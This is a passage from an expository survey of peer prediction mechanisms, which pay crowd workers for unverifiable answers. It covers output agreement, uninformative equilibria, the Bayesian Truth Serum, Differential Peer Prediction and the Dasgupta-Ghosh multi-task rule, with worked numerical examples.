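Strategy-proofness requires both, so the two payments must be equal. The same argument holds for any number of possible answers, and for a worker who reports on many tasks at once, with x standing for her whole list of answers. Her pay can depend on her peers' reports but not on her own.

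Auction theory describes a strategy-proof mechanism as offering each participant a menu of options. A crowd worker's menu contains only sums of money, and every worker would choose the largest, whatever she saw. A strategy-proof mechanism can therefore offer her only one sum, regardless of her answer.

The requester gains nothing by promising only that honesty will maximize a worker's average pay whatever strategies her peers use. A peer's strategy may be to give a certain answer regardless of the image, so this promise still covers every fixed set of reports.

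Flat pay makes honesty very weakly dominant for a worker who already has her signal, because every report earns her the same amount. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a requester satisfied with this guarantee can ask for the truth and pay a constant amount. But choosing option (a) on every question may be easier than answering honestly. If the pay is 1 and the effort of looking at an image is equivalent to losing 0.1, the worker's net payoff is 0.9 if she looks and 1 if she clicks without looking. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, warns that under flat pay some people may answer large numbers of questions for the money without trying to be accurate.

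### When peers ignore their signals

Peer prediction pays a worker by comparing her report with her peers' reports. It does not require honesty to be best against every fixed set of reports, and relies instead on her signal changing what she expects her peers to say. If she saw violence in an image, they probably did too, and a payment rule can use this to give "yes" the higher expected payment.

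If a worker's peers ignore their signals, her own signal gives her no information about what they will report. Her expected pay for reporting x, u(x), is therefore the same whether she saw "yes" or "no". For honesty to be strictly best, u(yes) would have to exceed u(no) when she saw "yes", and u(no) would have to exceed u(yes) when she saw "no". Both cannot be true, so honesty can at best tie with misreporting.

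Waggoner and Chen use this reasoning to prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict truthful equilibrium unless the designer assumes something about what the workers know. One worker may be well informed while her peers cannot tell the images apart. Their honest reports are then always the same, so they give her no reason to be honest. Kong applies this to effort, concluding that a mechanism cannot induce one worker to make an effort if the others make none. Because payment cannot be based on a correct answer, a worker's incentive to be careful depends on other workers being careful.

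### Output agreement

The simplest form of peer prediction is output agreement, which pays two workers if they give the same answer. Its best-known use was the ESP game of 2004, in which two players saw the same image, typed words for it and scored points when both typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen report that the game collected labels for over a hundred million images.

Suppose Mira and Tom each see an image and report whether it is violent. Shnayder and colleagues illustrate their model with the following probabilities for a pair of signals.

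| | Tom sees "yes" | Tom sees "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Mira sees "yes" | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Mira sees "no" | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Each of them sees "yes" with probability 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. If Mira sees "yes", the probability that Tom does too is 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. If she sees "no", the probability that he also sees "no" is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67.

Each earns 1 if their reports match and nothing otherwise. Mira's expected pay depends on what both of them do.

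| Mira's strategy | Tom is honest | Tom always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Always "yes" | 0.55 | 1 |
| Always "no" | 0.45 | 0 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | 0.30 | 0.45 |

If Tom is honest, Mira does best by being honest, so honesty by both is an equilibrium, worth 0.70 to each. If Tom always says "yes", she does best by always saying "yes", so both always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, worth 1 to each. In the second equilibrium they don't have to look at the images, and the requester learns nothing from their answers.

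Even if Tom is honest, Mira earns only 0.15 more by looking than by always saying "yes". If looking costs her 0.2, she will not look. The requester can fix this by raising the pay, since at 2 per match looking would earn her 0.30 more. But if both always said "yes", they would then earn 2 each, compared with 1.40 each if both were honest.

Honesty is not always an equilibrium. Suppose violent images are so common that both workers see "yes" with probability 0.80, both see "no" with probability 0.04, and each kind of disagreement has probability 0.08. If Mira sees "no", Tom also sees "no" with probability only 0.04/0.12, or one third, so she does better to report "yes". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes output agreement as a disguised guessing game in which players earn most by guessing the majority opinion. Similarly, a player in the ESP game who recognizes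 a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner may not know the species.

A worker may also have to mark an essay as good or bad when her impression of it is a number on a scale. According to *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025), rules that reward honesty when there are only two signals generally fail in this setting, because a worker whose impression falls near the dividing line may gain by misreporting it.

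Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium that elicits the workers' common knowledge, meaning what each knows, each knows the other knows, and so on. But the workers may not reach that equilibrium. In one of their examples, retold here with animals, a photograph shows a wolf with probability 0.40, a distant husky with probability 0.35 and a husky close up with probability 0.25. Mira can always tell wolves from huskies. Tom recognizes a husky only close up, and otherwise his best guess is a wolf.

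Mira reasons that if the animal is a husky, Tom will say "wolf" with probability 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. So she says "wolf" whatever she sees. Tom works this out and always says "wolf" too. They now agree every time, although 60% of the animals are huskies. They say "wolf" even about a close-up that both recognize as a husky.

### Equilibria that pay more than honesty

Before this analysis of output agreement, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings had found the same weakness in two more elaborate rules for rewarding customers' feedback (*Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, 2005). One rule pays a customer according to how well her report predicts the next customer's report. In their example, a customer who had a good experience expects a payment of 0.79 if everyone is honest, but she gets 0.95 if everyone always reports a good experience. They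 also mention that 99.1% of the feedback on eBay was positive at the time, which may mean that buyers had settled on always praising sellers or that most sales went well.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives a general result for rules that compare a report with a single other report, when there are two possible answers and honesty is a strict equilibrium. Every such rule also has an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information and the participants earn more than they would by being honest.

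For honesty to be an equilibrium under these conditions, a worker must be paid more for matching the peer than for failing to match, whichever answer the peer gives. An honest worker's expected pay is an average over four cases, two in which the reports match and two in which they do not, so it is less than the larger of the two payments for matching. If everyone always gives the answer that earns the larger payment, everyone receives it every time, and nobody gains by answering differently.

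Choosing the payments carefully does not remove the problem and can make it worse. In one example, customers review a plumber who probably does good work. A report of good work earns $1.54 if the other customer agrees, and a report of bad work earns $2.62. The larger payment persuades customers who have a rare bad experience to report it, because every customer expects to earn $1 more by being honest than by lying if the others are honest. But honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, while customers who all report bad work, whatever their experience, earn $2.62 each.

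Jurca and Faltings avoided this result by comparing each report with several others. With at least four participants, a rule can pay a participant when all but one of the others agree with her. Unanimous praise then earns almost nothing, and honest reporting becomes the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. But the designer must know the signal probabilities to calculate the payments, and their result covers only deterministic strategies.

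If workers can randomize, the requester cannot eliminate uninformative equilibria. Waggoner and Chen show that a mechanism has an uninformative equilibrium whenever the game without the signals has a Nash equilibrium, and John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and reports has one. Under output agreement, for instance, Mira and Tom could both toss coins, and neither could then raise their expected pay above 0.5. This equilibrium is less worrying than always saying "yes", because it pays less than honesty.

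Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, proved a related impossibility for workers who share a prejudice unrelated to the correct answers. If the mechanism has no correct answers to check against, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reports the prejudice, but a small number of known answers is enough to remove that equilibrium.

### Which part of the requirement to relax

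If strategy-proofness permits only flat pay, a requester who wants careful answers has to settle for a weaker guarantee. Tolerating small gains from lying can be a reasonable compromise in an auction, but it does little for crowdsourced answers. Call a rule ε-strategy-proof if a worker can never gain more than ε by misreporting, whatever her peers report. The pay for "yes" and the pay for "no" can then never differ by more than ε, so honesty can never beat a blind guess by more than ε. To persuade workers to make an effort that costs them 0.1, the requester must accept that in some cases a lie will gain them at least 0.1.

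Another approach depends on the number of participants. The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if honest reporting becomes arbitrarily close to optimal as the number of participants grows. Honesty has to be nearly optimal only on average, when the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance. Suppose an auctioneer sells 1,000 identical items and each winner pays the lowest winning bid. A bidder who wants one item can gain by underbidding only if her honest bid would have been the lowest winning bid. With many thousands of bidders this rarely happens, and the gain is small when it does. An auction in which winners pay their own bids is not strategy-proof in the large, because underbidding remains profitable however many rivals there are.

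Large numbers remove a bidder's influence over the price, but a large crowd does not help the requester in the same way, because a worker who always says "yes" is not trying to influence a price. Under Azevedo and Budish's condition, a participant's own type tells her nothing about the others' reports. For a crowd worker, this means that the expected payment for each answer does not depend on what she saw, just as when her peers ignore their signals. Honesty can then be nearly best for every signal only if all answers have nearly the same expected payment.

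Research on peer prediction has mostly required only that honesty be a worker's best response when the other workers are honest, not whatever they do. This condition is too weak, because output agreement satisfies it for Mira and Tom, who would still earn more if both always said "yes". Strong truthfulness therefore also requires that workers earn at least as much when all are honest as under any other combination of strategies.

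### Two definitions of strong truthfulness

Shnayder and colleagues compare honesty with every possible joint behaviour. Let E(F, G) be the expected pay when one worker uses strategy F and the other uses G, and let T be honesty. A mechanism is strongly truthful if

E(T, T) ≥ E(F, G)

for all strategies F and G, with equality only if both workers use the same permutation strategy, meaning that they relabel the answers in the same way. Honesty by both is itself the case in which the relabelling changes nothing. Their slightly weaker property, informed truthfulness, allows ties with other strategies as long as these make use of the signals.

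*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a mechanism needs the exception for relabelling if it does not know the probabilities in advance. Suppose the probabilities are reversed for a second crowd, so that both workers see "yes" with probability 0.30 and both see "no" with probability 0.40. If Mira and Tom swap "yes" and "no", their reports look exactly like the second crowd's honest reports, and the reverse holds if the second crowd swaps. To make honesty strictly better for Mira and Tom, a rule based only on reports would have to pay more for their honest pattern than for the second crowd's. To make it strictly better for the second crowd, the rule would have to pay less for Mira and Tom's pattern, so no such rule can do both.

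Other definitions compare honesty only with other equilibria. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023) calls a mechanism strongly truthful if honesty is a strict Bayes–Nash equilibrium and gives the workers a higher total expected pay than any other equilibrium, apart from relabellings. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) uses both versions, describing the goal as a comparison with all strategies in one place and with other equilibria in another.

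If two workers always receive the same pay, the two definitions agree. The joint behaviour that pays most then gives each worker the highest pay she can get, so neither gains by departing from it and it is an equilibrium. When the workers' payments differ, the definitions can disagree, because the workers may earn most in total from an arrangement that is not an equilibrium, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Such an arrangement tends to break down when each worker is free to depart from it, so comparing truth-telling only with other equilibria may be enough for strangers on a platform, but it does not protect against workers who can hold each other to a deal.

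Neither version of strong truthfulness implies strategy-proofness or follows from it. When workers care only about pay and effort, no payment rule can have both properties. Flat pay, for example, is strategy-proof but not strongly truthful. Under any strategy-proof rule, a worker's report does not affect her pay, so if her peer is honest, she earns the same by always saying "yes" as by telling the truth. Both versions of strong truthfulness require that she earn less by always saying "yes".

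A rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 shows the other side of the conflict. It pays Mira and Tom 1 each if their answers to the same question match and charges them 1 each if their answers to two different questions match. If both are honest, they match on the same question with probability 0.70 and on different questions with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so each expects 0.195. The expected payments for the other combinations of strategies are as follows.

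| Mira's strategy | Tom is honest | Tom swaps "yes" and "no" | Tom always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.195 | −0.195 | 0 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | −0.195 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shnayder and colleagues prove that this rule is strongly truthful when there are two answers and each worker's signal makes the same signal more likely for the other. Workers no longer gain by always saying "yes", and no pair of strategies earns them more on average than both being honest. But if Tom swaps his answers, Mira loses 0.195 on average by being honest and would earn 0.195 by swapping hers too.

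## One question: paying workers for predicting a peer's answer

Output agreement pays Mira for guessing the majority answer, so she may hide an unusual one. A requester can avoid this by paying her according to how well her answer predicts Tom's. If Mira saw no violence in an image, Tom is more likely than usual to have seen none, even when violent images are so common that he probably saw some. To pay for this evidence, the requester needs a way to pay for forecasts.

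### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she stated and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if she earns more on average by stating her true belief than by stating anything else.

The simplest rule, which pays the worker the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, is not proper. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports q, her expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is greatest at q = 1, so she maximizes her expected payment by reporting that rain is certain.

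The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of that probability instead. She then expects

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is greatest at q = 0.7. Her expected score is −0.61 there, −0.69 if she states 0.5, and −0.76 if she states 0.9. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a probability is negative. The requester can add the same amount to every payment, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing the best forecast.

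The quadratic rule is also strictly proper. It pays 2q − q² if it rains and 1 − q² if it does not, and a forecaster who misstates her belief loses, on average, the square of her error.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, applied scoring rules to answers that nobody can check. The worker gives only her answer. The requester uses it to forecast a peer's report, then scores the forecast against what the peer actually reports.

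In the running example, where both workers see "yes" with probability 0.40 and both see "no" with probability 0.30, the logarithmic rule gives these payments.

| Mira reports | Implied probability that Tom says "yes" | Payment if Tom says "yes" | Payment if Tom says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.73 | −0.32 | −1.30 |
| "No" | 0.33 | −1.10 | −0.41 |

Suppose Tom is honest. If Mira saw "yes", she expects about −0.59 from telling the truth and −0.91 from lying. If she saw "no", she expects −0.64 from telling the truth and −0.97 from lying. Both being honest is therefore a strict equilibrium.

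The method also works when violent images are so common that output agreement leads Mira to report "yes" when she sees "no". If, as before, both workers see "yes" with probability 0.80 and both see "no" with probability 0.04, the method treats a "no" from Mira as a forecast that Tom says "yes" with probability 0.67. This is what she believes when she sees "no". Her expected score is then −0.64 if she reports "no" and −0.86 if she reports "yes".

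Miller and colleagues show that there is always a strictly proper rule that works if different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer's signal, and that this condition fails only by coincidence. Mira doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust that the requester calculated correctly and that Tom is honest.

They also show how to pay for effort. If Tom is honest, Mira earns −0.61 on average by looking at the image and −0.76 by always saying "yes", so looking earns her 0.15 more. If looking costs her 0.2, the requester can multiply every payment by 1.5, which raises the difference to 0.225, and then add a constant to keep all the payments above zero.

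But two workers who always say "yes" get about −0.32 each, while honest workers average −0.61. This is also an equilibrium, since a worker who said "no" when the peer always says "yes" would get −1.10. Always saying "no" pays −0.41 each and is an equilibrium too. As with output agreement, multiplying the payments to encourage effort widens the gap. Jurca and Faltings found this weakness in every such rule that compares one yes-or-no report with a single other.

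### What the requester must know

The requester needs the joint probabilities of the workers' signals to fill in the payment table. If she gets them wrong, truthful reporting may not even be an equilibrium.

Suppose she calculates the payments from last month's images, when violence was common and the probabilities were 0.80, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. This month's images follow the running example, and the workers know it. A "yes" from Mira now counts as a forecast of 0.91 that Tom says "yes", and a "no" counts as a forecast of 0.67. If Mira sees violence, she believes the chance that Tom says "yes" is 0.73, which is closer to the second forecast. She expects −0.59 from saying "no" and −0.72 from truthfully saying "yes". If she sees no violence, "no" is still her best answer, so she says "no" to every image.

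Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this assumes the past ratings were honest. If people rated honestly without being paid to, the requester doesn't need to pay for honesty, and if they did not, she will learn the wrong probabilities. The objection is weaker if she can estimate from a small batch of reliable labels bought from experts, but she has to buy a new batch whenever the mix of images changes.

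*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) cites a 2011 proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with only one question, no mechanism of this kind can make honesty a strict equilibrium if the requester does not know the probabilities and workers report only their signals. The requester therefore has to ask workers for something more, usually a forecast of a peer's answer.

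### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the first such mechanism, the Bayesian Truth Serum, in 2004. Each worker gives her own answer and predicts what share of the crowd will give each answer. The requester pays her for both. Her prediction earns a logarithmic score against the actual shares, and her answer earns

ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n predictions. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the crowd predicted.

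To see why this rewards honesty, suppose that 48% of images are violent. A worker sees "yes" with probability 7/8 if the image is violent and 1/4 if it is harmless. Two workers' signals then have the same probabilities as in the running example. Workers who see "yes" predict that 73% of the crowd will say "yes", and workers who see "no" predict 33%.

| Image | Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
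|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | "Yes" | 87.5% | 66% | +0.28 |
| Violent | "No" | 12.5% | 30% | −0.89 |
| Harmless | "Yes" | 25% | 41% | −0.48 |
| Harmless | "No" | 75% | 53% | +0.34 |

If Mira sees "yes", she believes the image is violent with probability 0.76, and she expects +0.10 from an honest answer and −0.60 from a lie. If she sees "no", she expects +0.18 from an honest answer and −0.38 from a lie. In both cases, she expects her answer to be more common than the crowd predicts, because people who saw the opposite predict too few answers like hers.

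The requester never uses the 48%, the 7/8 or the 1/4, but the workers need to know them, because the proof assumes that they all share the same beliefs about how signals arise. The proof also assumes that workers are interchangeable and that their signals are independent given the kind of image.

The serum also needs a large crowd. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people rating a product that is good with probability 0.7. Each person has a good experience with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.1 if it is bad. Someone who has a good experience expects a score of −0.45 if she reports it honestly and +0.30 if she reports a bad one, even when the other two are honest. The number of people needed depends on the probabilities, so a requester who doesn't know them cannot tell whether her crowd is large enough. A worker's possible loss is also unlimited if she predicts that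 nobody will give a certain answer and somebody does.

### A version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, first published in 2012, for groups of three or more workers and questions with two possible answers. Workers report the same two things as before, but are paid differently for their answers.

Suppose Ines joins Mira and Tom. To pay Mira, the requester takes Tom's forecast and shifts it up if Mira says "yes" and down by the same amount if she says "no". The shift is the largest that would keep the forecast between 0 and 1 in either direction. The requester then scores this adjusted forecast against Ines's answer with the quadratic rule. Mira also receives a separate quadratic score for her own forecast.

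The table below gives the adjusted forecasts that Ines will say "yes", based on the probabilities above. The last two columns show what Mira would forecast if she knew her own signal and Tom's.

| Tom's signal | His forecast | Adjusted if Mira says "yes" | Adjusted if Mira says "no" | True chance if Mira saw "yes" | True chance if Mira saw "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
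| "No" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

In every case, the honest report leads to the adjusted forecast that is closer to the true chance. This holds in general because Tom's forecast uses only his own signal, so adding a "yes" from Mira must raise the true chance above his forecast, and adding a "no" must lower it. The quadratic rule penalizes the squared distance from the true chance, so she does best by moving the forecast in the right direction. The logarithmic rule would not work here because it does not always favour the closer of two forecasts.

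All payments lie between 0 and 2, so no worker can owe money. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the method to questions with more than two answers.

The robust version is no longer strongly truthful. If all three workers say "yes" to everything and forecast "yes" with certainty, each earns 2, the most the rule can pay, while honest workers average about 1.56 in this example. No worker gains by deviating alone. Witkowski and Parkes propose a fix for groups of four or more. The requester sets a total budget, secretly leaves out one worker at random, pays the others by the rule and gives the remainder to the worker left out. Since the total is fixed, every equilibrium, lazy or honest, pays the group the same amount.

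### Differential Peer Prediction

*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, 2023) presents two mechanisms, both called Differential Peer Prediction, that are strongly truthful with only three workers. One worker, the target, gives an answer, and another, the expert, forecasts it. The third, the source, gives an answer that may help the expert improve her forecast.

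Suppose Mira is the expert. The steps are the same in both mechanisms.

1. Tom and Ines report their answers.
2. The requester picks one of them at random as the target and makes the other the source.
3. Mira learns who the target is and forecasts the target's answer from her own signal.
4. Mira sees the source's answer and makes a second forecast.

Let L₁ and L₂ be the logarithms of the probabilities that her first and second forecasts gave to the target's actual answer. One mechanism rewards the source for the improvement, L₂ − L₁, and the other rewards the target for it.

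| Role | Source mechanism | Target mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | L₁ + L₂ | L₁ + L₂ |
| Target | 0 | L₂ − L₁ |
| Source | L₂ − 3L₁ | −2L₁ |
| Total | 2(L₂ − L₁) | 2(L₂ − L₁) |

The expert, Mira, is honest because she earns a proper score for each forecast. In the source mechanism, the source can influence only her second forecast, since she has already made the first. The source therefore wants the second forecast to be as accurate as possible, and an honest answer helps Mira most. The target earns nothing, so has no incentive to lie or to be honest. But Tom and Ines do not know which of them is the source when they answer, so each has a strict incentive to be honest.

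The target mechanism is less intuitive, because Tom earns more when his own answer turns out to be the one that Ines's answer made more likely. Write m for Mira's signal, t for Tom's answer and s for Ines's. If Mira forecasts correctly, Tom's payment is

ln[P(t | m, s) ÷ P(t | m)] = ln[P(s | m, t) ÷ P(s | m)].

Both sides equal the logarithm of P(t, s | m) ÷ [P(t | m) P(s | m)], which is symmetric in t and s. The right side is the logarithmic score for a forecast of Ines's answer based on Tom's, minus an amount that Tom cannot affect. So Tom is in the same position as a worker under the method of Miller and colleagues, except that Mira's forecasts replace the requester's probabilities.

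Suppose Mira saw "yes". She first gives Tom a 0.73 chance of saying "yes", then raises it to 0.82 if Ines says "yes" or lowers it to 0.47 if Ines says "no". Tom earns 0.13 if he and Ines both say "yes", 0.67 if they both say "no", and −0.44 if they disagree. Averaged over what Mira might have seen, if Tom saw "yes", he expects 0.03 from reporting it truthfully and −0.19 from lying. If he saw "no", he expects 0.06 from reporting it truthfully and −0.11 from lying.

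This works only with the logarithmic rule. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with three possible answers in which the target mechanism uses the quadratic rule. An honest target expects a payment of 0.0878, but he expects 0.0990 if he reports the second answer whenever he sees the first. In the source mechanism, honesty is still an equilibrium under any strictly proper rule, but it may no longer pay the most if the rule isn't logarithmic.

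### Why honesty pays the most, and when it does not

When everyone is honest, the average of L₂ − L₁ equals the mutual information between the target's and source's signals, given the expert's signal. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Altering or blurring a signal can never make it more informative about something else, a result called the data-processing inequality. So if Tom or Ines sometimes lies or guesses, or always gives the same answer, their reports reveal at most as much about each other as their signals did.

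In the running example, the three honest workers together earn 0.083 on average. If Tom and Ines always say "yes", Mira is certain of that answer from the start, so her forecast cannot improve and the total is 0.

Relabelling still pays the same as truth-telling, which is unavoidable when the mechanism has no access to the workers' probabilities. If Tom and Ines both swap "yes" and "no" and Mira knows it, she swaps her forecasts too, and every payment stays the same. Swapping takes as much effort as answering honestly, so workers have little reason to prefer it.

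The comparison applies only to equilibria, although one of their theorems is worded to cover all joint behaviour. Suppose Tom and Ines always say "yes", and Mira first forecasts "yes" with probability 0.01 and then with certainty. Because her forecast improves so much, the three earn 9.2 in total, over a hundred times what honesty pays. This is not an equilibrium, because Mira loses 4.6 and would do better to forecast honestly. Three strangers therefore could not sustain the scheme, but one person controlling all three accounts could. A requester could limit the damage by rejecting extreme forecasts, with some loss of accuracy.

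Expected pay also differs between the roles, which the total does not show. In the target mechanism, an honest Mira expects about −1.18 as the expert, but she gets 0 if the other two always say "yes". She therefore prefers the second case, and a bonus paid in both cases would not change that. Schoenebeck and Yu address this by having each worker play all three roles. If the workers' signals are also interchangeable, honesty then gives each worker the highest expected pay of any equilibrium in which they all behave alike.

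### The cost of asking for probabilities

Differential Peer Prediction makes weaker assumptions than the Bayesian Truth Serum. The workers can differ (Tom can be stricter than Ines, for instance), and the signals can be continuous, though the guarantee is then slightly weaker. But the three workers must share correct beliefs about how their signals are related, and the expert must be able to express those beliefs as probabilities.

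Forecasting a peer's answer is a lot to ask of someone who earns a few cents for labelling an image. With separate roles, the requester pays three workers and gets two labels. If every worker takes every role, she gets three labels, but the workers must also make six forecasts in total. Questions with many possible answers take more work, because a full forecast needs a probability for each answer.

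Under the logarithmic rule, Mira may face an infinite penalty if she rounds a chance of 1% down to 0. Miller and colleagues point out that the rule is sensitive to small errors in low probabilities, which people tend to judge badly. They also cite a 1989 experiment in which subjects learned, with training and feedback, that honest forecasts paid best. Such training may be worthwhile for people who grade essays all term, but less so for workers who stay for ten minutes.

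Schoenebeck and Yu reduce the expert's work in a single-round version. The requester asks Mira for one forecast, chosen at random, without showing her Ines's answer. It may be a plain forecast, or one that supposes Ines said "yes" or one that supposes she said "no". A forecast based on a supposition counts only if Ines really gave that answer. Because the logarithmic score depends only on the probability of what happened, Mira can state a single number, such as the chance that Tom said "yes". The workers can then answer in any order. This version does not work for continuous answers, since the supposed answer would almost never match the real one.

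Witkowski and Parkes use forecasts to drop the assumption that workers share the same beliefs. In one of their mechanisms, a worker forecasts a peer's answer before and after seeing the item, and the requester infers what she saw from whether her forecast rose or fell. This suits hotel guests, who can make one forecast when they book and another after their stay, but not opinion polls, where people already have opinions before they are asked. The mechanism also requires two forecasts from every worker and works only for questions with two possible answers.

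Another way to save the workers' time is to use a learning algorithm as the expert. Schoenebeck and Yu consider the target mechanism better suited to this, because its second forecast can draw on many workers' answers, whereas the source mechanism needs a single answer to improve the forecast noticeably. The algorithm has to learn how workers' answers are related from their answers to other questions, and those answers may be misleading. If two reviewers agree about dramas but always disagree about comedies, an algorithm given only their ratings will find a weak relationship overall and forecast badly for both kinds of film. A human expert who has watched the film can take its genre into account.

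## Many tasks: paying for agreement beyond chance

If two workers label only one image, a requester cannot tell whether they agree because they both looked at it or because they both always say "yes". If they label several images, the requester can also compare one worker's answer on one image with the other's answer on a different image. Workers who look at the images agree more often on the same image than on different ones, whereas workers who always say "yes" agree equally often in both cases.

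Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, built their payment rule on this difference. Workers report only their answers, not forecasts. The requester needs to know that workers who look at an image do better than guessing and that the images are not all of one kind, but does not need to know the signal probabilities.

### The mechanism step by step

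The rule for a pair of workers has four steps.

1. The requester gives Mira and Tom at least two images each, of which they share at least one. Together they have at least three different images.
2. Mira and Tom label their images separately, without knowing which ones they share.
3. The requester picks a shared image as the bonus image. She then picks two penalty images, one that Mira labelled and a different one that Tom labelled.
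4. Each worker earns 1 if their labels for the bonus image match. Each loses 1 if Mira's label for her penalty image matches Tom's label for his.

Suppose Mira labels images A and B, and Tom labels B, C and D. Both say "yes" to B, the bonus image. Mira says "no" to A, while Tom says "no" to C and "yes" to D. If the requester draws C as Tom's penalty image, the penalty labels match and each worker earns 0. If the requester draws D, the penalty labels differ and each earns 1, so the average is 0.5. If both had said "yes" to everything, they would have earned 0 with either draw.

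The requester can reduce the role of luck without changing the expected payment by averaging over all the available penalty images. The original rule allows this because it subtracts the rate at which the two workers would agree by chance, given their label frequencies on other images. Adding 1 to every payment ensures that nobody owes money.

The expected penalty is higher for more common labels. Suppose violent images are so common that each worker sees "yes" 88% of the time. If Mira sees "no", Tom still says "yes" to the same image with probability 0.67, so output agreement leads her to say "yes". Under the new rule, a "yes" earns her 0.67 on average when the image is the bonus image but costs her 0.88 on average when it is her penalty image, because Tom says "yes" to 88% of the other images. A "no" earns 0.33 and costs 0.12. Her expected net payment is therefore 0.21 if she tells the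 truth and -0.21 if she lies.

This calculation requires that each image be a penalty image as often as it is a bonus image, and that Mira cannot tell which role it has. If she knew that an image would only be a penalty image, she would give it the label that Tom uses less. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore balance the two roles across each worker's images. Shnayder and colleagues assign the roles at random and show the images to each worker in a random order. A worker who looks at some images and guesses on others then earns, on average, what she would earn by mixing the two strategies at the same rate on every image. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that two shared images are enough, because the bonus image can also be one worker's penalty image.

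### Effort, and the equilibrium in which nobody looks

In the model of Dasgupta and Ghosh, each image has a correct label, and a worker who does not look gets it right half the time. Workers who look may differ in accuracy, and the requester doesn't need to know how accurate each one is. Suppose that a share h of the images is violent, and that Mira is right with probability p and Tom with probability q. If both are honest, each expects to earn

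2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h)

for each bonus image. This rises with Mira's accuracy, so careful work pays more, and it is zero if either of them guesses.

The expected payment also depends on how varied the images are. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, each worker expects 0.24 if half the images are violent, but only about 0.0095 if 1% are. A requester searching for such rare images must therefore pay about 25 times as much per match to give the same incentive. She can calculate a sufficient rate in advance only if she knows a limit on how one-sided the mix of images can be.

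Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that looking at every image and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any worker more, if workers have no reason to treat some images differently from others. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody looks and everyone earns 0 on average.

They propose removing this equilibrium with a few trusted workers, such as teaching assistants in a course or people with long records of accurate work. If there is any chance that Mira's peer is a trusted worker, she earns more on average by looking than by guessing. The requester can use the same payment rule for everyone and does not need to know who the trusted workers are.

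However, the gain from looking shrinks as the share of trusted workers falls. In the running example, if 1% of Mira's peers are trusted and the rest guess, she gains 0.00195 per bonus image by looking. If looking costs her the equivalent of 0.1, the requester has to pay more than 51 per match to make looking worthwhile. If all her peers looked, about 0.51 would be enough. A small group of trusted workers can therefore remove the bad equilibrium in theory, but the requester may not be able to afford the payments this requires.

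### The Delta matrix

Shnayder and colleagues simplified the analysis of this rule with a table called the Delta matrix. For each pair of signals, its entry is the probability that Mira and Tom receive those signals from the same image, minus the probability that they would receive them from two unrelated images, which is the product of the signals' separate probabilities. In the running example, both see "yes" with probability 0.40, and each sees "yes" with probability 0.55, so the entry for two "yes" signals is 0.40 − 0.55² = 0.0975.

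| | Tom sees "yes" | Tom sees "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Mira sees "yes" | 0.0975 | −0.0975 |
| Mira sees "no" | −0.0975 | 0.0975 |

A positive entry means that the two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. Every row and column sums to zero, because if receiving one signal makes some of the peer's signals more likely, it must make others less likely.

The expected payment for a bonus image is the sum of the entries for which Mira's and Tom's reports match. Their strategies determine which entries these are.

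If both are honest, or both swap "yes" and "no", their reports match when their signals do, which gives 0.0975 + 0.0975 = 0.195 as before. If both always say "yes", all four entries count and add up to 0. If Mira always says "yes" and Tom is honest, only the entries in the column where Tom sees "yes" count, and they also add up to 0.

### More than two answers

The same payment rule can be used for questions with many possible answers, and the Delta matrix makes it easy to check when the rule is strongly truthful. Shnayder and colleagues call signals categorical if receiving one signal makes every other signal less likely than usual for the peer. The Delta matrix then has positive entries on the diagonal, where the two signals are the same, and negative entries everywhere else.

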